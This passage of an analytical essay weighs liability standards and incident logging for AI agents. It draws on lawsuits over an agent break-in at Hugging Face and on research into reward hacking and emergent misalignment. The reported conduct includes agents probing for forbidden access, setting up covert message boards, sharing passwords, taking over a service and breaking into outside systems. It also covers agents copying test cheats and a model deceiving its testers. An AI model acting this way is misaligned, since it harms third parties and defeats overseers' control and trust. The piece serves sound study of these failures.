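One objection to strict liability is that it would deter useful work. If the developer in the example earned only $500,000 a year from its agents and no further fix existed, a $600,000 bill would make it withdraw them, even if hotels were gaining $5 million. The usual reply is that the developer could charge the hotels more, since they are gaining so much. That works for a company selling to hotels, but not for developers who give their models away, and smaller companies may struggle to buy insurance. If the agents did more harm than good, withdrawing them would be the right result.

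Unforeseeable harm is a harder problem for standards of care than for strict liability, because whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how we describe it. Hardly anyone would have predicted that an agent would log in to a laundry to compare prices, but many people could have predicted that an agent would use a password it found. Hilbert asks only whether the category of harm was foreseeable, but we can make almost any harm foreseeable by choosing a wide enough category. Strict liability avoids this argument, but it makes a developer pay for some harm that it could have done nothing about. The threat of paying can prevent such harm only by making the developer release fewer agents or study them for longer, so the case for compensation rests on who can best bear the loss.

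A developer whose agents caused a catastrophe might go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so the prospect of paying wouldn't deter it enough. Weil has therefore also proposed punitive damages, without proof of malice or recklessness, when an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. The objection that it is unfair to punish blameless people also has more force here than against compensation, because the court would be imposing something called a punishment on a company that might have been careful.

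### Proceedings over the Hugging Face break-in

Two lawsuits in California are testing some of these ideas. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the nonprofit isn't asking for damages but wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

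The nonprofit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone else to access one. It also relies on AB 316, a state law in force since 1 January. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

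AB 316 removes one defense, but OpenAI can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the break-in, and the nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint alleges that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. The best public evidence for this is that OpenAI's staff noticed agents using an improvised message board in late June and let the test continue. That shows they knew the agents were misbehaving, but not that they knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems.

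California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" for knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He also accuses it of deceiving the public about safety. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objects that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

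Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Neither remedy depends on how much Hugging Face lost, because a court could order better safeguards to prevent future harm and calculate the profits from what OpenAI gained. The case is therefore mainly about the company's care and honesty, though the break-in prompted it.

OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This may be true, and it matters to whether OpenAI was worse than its competitors. But it also suggests the whole industry knew about the risk, which makes it harder for any of these companies to call the next break-in unforeseeable. American courts don't treat common practice as proof of reasonable care, because a whole industry can be careless.

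The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has also opened an investigation. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* adds that the agency plans to seek testimony from executives at leading AI developers.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, used to worry more about the effect of enforcement on innovation. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed penalising the company Rytr for offering a writing tool that other people could use to make fake reviews. On 25 September 2026 he said that talking about AI agents as if they were people was a way for companies to avoid liability. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

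He is right that renaming a tool an "agent" shouldn't excuse its owner. But his example is easy because the tool did what its user said. The bookkeeper, by contrast, told the agent to look into some bills, and it broke into a laundry. Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" is more helpful in such a case, since a log of who authorised what could show whether the hotel had set any limits and whether the agent ignored them.

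### New rules in America and Europe

Ferguson doesn't think this is the time for new laws, and the Trump administration has taken a similar position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. These statements leave open whether a careful developer has to pay.

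Two proposals in Congress differ on when developers should be liable. According to Stanciuc, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers to a standard of care, making them liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Hawley had told a Senate hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, that fits Trahan's bill better than his own proposal, because it makes no exception for developers who took care. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party.

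The European Union is closer to strict liability, but only for some kinds of loss. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985, and member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products, now including software, that companies put on the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money they lose. It gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

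Even when liability doesn't depend on fault, the injured person must show that the product was defective, roughly that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, although courts can sometimes presume a defect. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers the loss of data only if nobody was using the data professionally. A woman whose agent destroys her family photographs could therefore claim the cost of recovering them. The laundry could not claim for its investigation, and neither could Hugging Face or PocketOS if the same thing happened to them in Europe next year.

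The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's lapse had caused the harm. It later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again.

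The European Parliament's centrist parties disagree about AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member argued that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we never call it innovative". An exploding charger is obviously defective, but an agent that does its job properly 1,999 times and then logs in to a laundry's system is harder to classify. A court would first have to decide how reliable people are entitled to expect such an agent to be.

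## Which standard helps more in correcting a model and predicting its behaviour?

After a developer compensates the victim of a model's break-in, someone still has to change the model or its surroundings to prevent another break-in, and predict whether the change will be enough. Neither task requires deciding who deserves blame.

Developers largely train models by outcome, rewarding whatever earns a high score. That can include misconduct, so judging by outcome is a less obvious choice here than it may seem.

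### How a reward for results can teach misconduct

Suppose a training task is impossible because a file it depends on is missing. A model attempts the task 1,000 times. In 980 attempts it searches only where it is allowed to, doesn't find the file and earns no reward. In the other 20 it searches somewhere it has no permission to access, and in five of these it finds a copy and finishes the task. Only those five attempts earn a reward, so training on this task teaches the model to search without permission.

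In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described something similar in the training of the model that drove the Hugging Face break-in. Some training tasks were broken, and the model probed for access it wasn't supposed to have, especially when a tool it expected didn't work. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent got around the limits on its access and changed the time. Attempts like this earned a reward, and such probing became more common over part of one training run.

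The reward is the most likely explanation for the rise, because the training procedure strengthens rewarded behaviour. But the model was also becoming more capable, and might have found more ways to go out of bounds even without the reward. OpenAI could check by repeating the run without the broken tasks.

A defender of judging by outcomes could reply that the scorer measured too few outcomes. Training on outcomes can even teach a model to be careful. An agent that deletes files without checking might lose a customer's records in one attempt out of 50, compared with one in 5,000 for an agent that checks. If the scorer deducts points for lost records, checking earns a higher score on average, and luck hardly affects that average over thousands of attempts. Punishing accidents may teach people to be careful in a similar way, though people get far fewer attempts.

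This holds only when the scorer detects the harm, and designers can't list every possible harm in advance. They also can't penalise every unexpected route to a good result. OpenAI points out that most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files, and that people often want clever shortcuts from an agent. We have to know the purpose of the task to tell a welcome shortcut from cheating.

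### The same code for different purposes

Some experiments kept a model's training outputs the same and changed only the purpose they seemed to serve. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known one, which several of the same researchers had published in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without any warning. Afterwards, the model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread of misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

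The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but rewrote the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. That model didn't misbehave more widely. Their explanation was that an assistant who helps a teacher needn't have bad intentions, while one who slips security holes into a customer's program probably does. Anyone who judged the two sets of training examples only by their code would have expected the same effect from both.

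The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, both very large. It also appeared late in training. In one run, a model had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill before its other answers got worse, so stopping early would have prevented most of the damage without changing the implied purpose.

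In a smaller model, the teaching requests gave no visible protection against misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that at the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code requested for teaching. But by the end of training, the versions trained on teaching requests gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those trained without them.

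### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published a similar result about reward hacking, which *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes. Anthropic rewarded models on programming tasks with exploitable flaws. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and undermine oversight. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, models still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct mostly didn't follow, just as a footballer doesn't learn to break the rules by handling the ball in a practice game where the coach allows it.

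*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of such instructions. One reads, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", and adds that this will help the developers find flaws. Another says that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would cheat in this way. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that in Anthropic's study, describing cheating as misaligned made the wider misconduct worse.

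Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating. They then measured wider misconduct in several ways, including a scenario where a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague. Across five training runs for each condition, models that had learned to cheat without permission behaved worse than models that had never learned to cheat, while models that had cheated with permission scored about the same as those that had never learned to.

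Other teams had less success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried several open models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but their wider misconduct varied greatly. One framed the colleague in 65% of tests, while others hardly misbehaved. The team compared different instructions on only one model, and permission brought no clear benefit there.

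In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two models on a wider variety of tasks. Both cheated often but showed almost no other misconduct. The researchers then tried to induce other misconduct by telling a model during training that cheating would be "terrible and evil". The model cheated less for a while, then went back to it. It never mentioned the instruction in its reasoning, and its behaviour elsewhere hardly changed. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a bad character. So permission to cheat can stop cheating from spreading into other misconduct, but in some models it hardly spreads in the first place.

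### Did the models learn a purpose or a context?

None of these experiments directly measures what a model intends. In the insecure-code study, the model learned from examples it hadn't written, so the purpose behind them wasn't its own. The researchers varied the purpose a reader would attribute to the assistant in those examples. Their explanation requires the model to infer what kind of assistant would write such code and then behave more like that assistant.

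A simpler explanation is that the model links bad behaviour to the context in which it learned it. A model that has learned to misbehave when somebody mentions a class would seem fine in any test that doesn't mention one. Dubiński and colleagues checked for this by asking ordinary questions with an added remark about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the remark and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code behaved well either way.

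Two papers add evidence that context matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching examples still write insecure code about as often as the others, and that mentioning teaching cybersecurity brings back some of the wider misconduct. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed misconduct when they produced activity inside the model closer to that of the original training context. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than its wording did.

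But context can't easily explain GPT-4o's results. After training on the teaching examples, it gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, even with the remark about class materials, whereas the version trained on plain insecure code gave them 20% of the time on the original eight questions. If the teaching requests had merely confined the bad behaviour to conversations about classes, we would expect a much higher figure. The implied purpose therefore seems to have changed what GPT-4o learned, unless some untested phrase would bring the behaviour back.

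Changing what a model says about cheating is not enough to change what it learns from cheating. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat for reward, it behaved worse on wider tests of its behaviour than models that weren't trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny think a few hundred million words of text couldn't undo the link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in its original training.

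The same method worked when there was no old link to undo. A model trained on documents that associated cheating with judging acts by their consequences made more such judgments once it had learned to cheat. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could adopt different values from identical later training, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on first.

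To correct a model, a developer has to know what a training example will teach, which depends on the example's apparent purpose as well as its result. Good behaviour on one test may also be of little use in predicting behaviour in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when it had to answer in a code-like format.

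### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can also change without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly on programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade, but it could instead report the fault or submit correct code that failed. Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

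Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid considers two explanations: an accepted cheat may act as permission, and it also shows other agents a method that works. One sentence of permission, saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, was enough to make 30 of 68 agents working alone cheat. Rejection withdraws the permission but leaves the method visible, so deleting the rejected cheat from the record would probably prevent more cheating than labelling it. Cheating also fell, from 54 of 84 agents to 18, when an honest teammate warned the others by naming the faulty test and repeating the rule.

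The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. But when fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39% cheated. In these experiments, then, much of the tendency depended on the conversation, and a developer could remove much of it by starting a new one. That wouldn't work for a habit learned in training.

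Claude Opus 5.5 was less easily led. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Someone trying to predict the models' behaviour from tests of gpt-5.6-luna and Claude each working alone would have seen much less of the difference between them.

### Stopping a release before any harm

Developers sometimes have to act before there is any damage to assess. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected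 to launch the model in October, and it was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

Someone who judged only by actual harm would have had no reason to stop the launch. But the decision didn't depend on finding bad intent either, because a model that keeps exceeding its instructions is dangerous when millions of people use it, even if it does so by mistake. OpenAI could have reached the same decision by estimating future outcomes.

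The finding about deception is different because it affects how far the estimate can be trusted. If a model misleads the people testing it, the rate they measure may be too low. If it exceeds its instructions in order to reach a goal, it may do so more often when the goal is harder to reach, so a test on easy tasks would be a poor guide to its behaviour on difficult ones.

### The case for measuring severity

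The opposing view is that developers should worry less about what a model was trying to do and more about how much damage it can cause. Investigators have to infer motives from often misleading evidence, but they can count lost records, stolen passwords and hours of disruption. A company with time to investigate only three of ten incidents would sensibly start with the most harmful.

A harmless motive also doesn't make a dangerous system safe. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in as a by-product of models trying to solve their test. Much of its response would make sense whatever the agents' motives. It restricted network access, put agents in more isolated environments and expanded its monitoring.

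This is a strong argument against excusing a model because it meant well. But knowing that the agents got past the restrictions on purpose is still useful, because it helps predict whether a repair will last. Locking a folder probably solves the problem if an agent opened it by accident, but an agent that went there to get something it needs may look for another way in.

OpenAI's experience in July shows the difference between repairing damage and correcting the behaviour that caused it. On 4 July, heavy use by agents knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software. Staff investigated, found that somebody had taken control of the service, and closed the weaknesses they found. They restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave each other messages and a new route to the internet, and within a week they had broken into Hugging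 Face. The staff had repaired the damage competently, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and the same tendency to look for a way out.

### What two incident logs would miss

Suppose a company keeps two logs of its agents' misconduct. In the intention log, staff record every case where an agent seems to have tried to do something forbidden or harmful, whether or not it succeeded. In the outcome log, they record every case where something was lost, damaged or disrupted. The table applies both logs to events at OpenAI and PocketOS and to one invented near miss.

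| Event | Intention log | Outcome log |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet and fails | Recorded | Missed |
| Agents leave notes asking each other for a missing file | Probably missed, since they only want the file | Missed |
| Agents take over an internal service, and their heavy use knocks it out | Takeover recorded, but perhaps not the outage | Outage recorded |
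| Agents try to fool a scorer that doesn't exist | Recorded | Missed |
| An agent deletes PocketOS's live database, thinking it is a test copy | Recorded only as a deletion without permission | Recorded as a serious loss |
| An agent deletes files without checking them, and they turn out to be worthless | Missed | Missed |

The first two events happened in May, two months before the break-in. In the first, the agent was working on a spreadsheet that depended on online documents it couldn't open. In the second, an agent left a polite request for a protein database file. Such notes grew into the message board that agents later used to share passwords. Neither event did any harm, so the outcome log would have contained no warning until the service failed in July. The first event would have appeared in the intention log if someone had read the agent's reasoning and interpreted it correctly.

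An intention standard might also have flagged too much. Staff who recorded every suspicious remark in millions of attempts would have had a very long list with few entries that mattered, and would have needed some measure of severity to decide which to read first. If they treated a lack of bad intent as a reason to close a case, they would have given the PocketOS deletion less attention than it deserved.

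OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a restriction and unauthorised contact between agents, with a response for each level of severity. This planned remedy fits neither log exactly. Under it, staff could have reported the May notes without deciding whether the agents meant any harm or waiting for them to do some. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

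The company would still overlook careless near misses unless it also recorded skipped precautions. An agent may delete files without checking them a hundred times before it destroys anything of value, and its reasoning may contain nothing suspicious because it never thought about the risk. To find this carelessness, staff would have to look through successful jobs for checks that the agent should have made but skipped.
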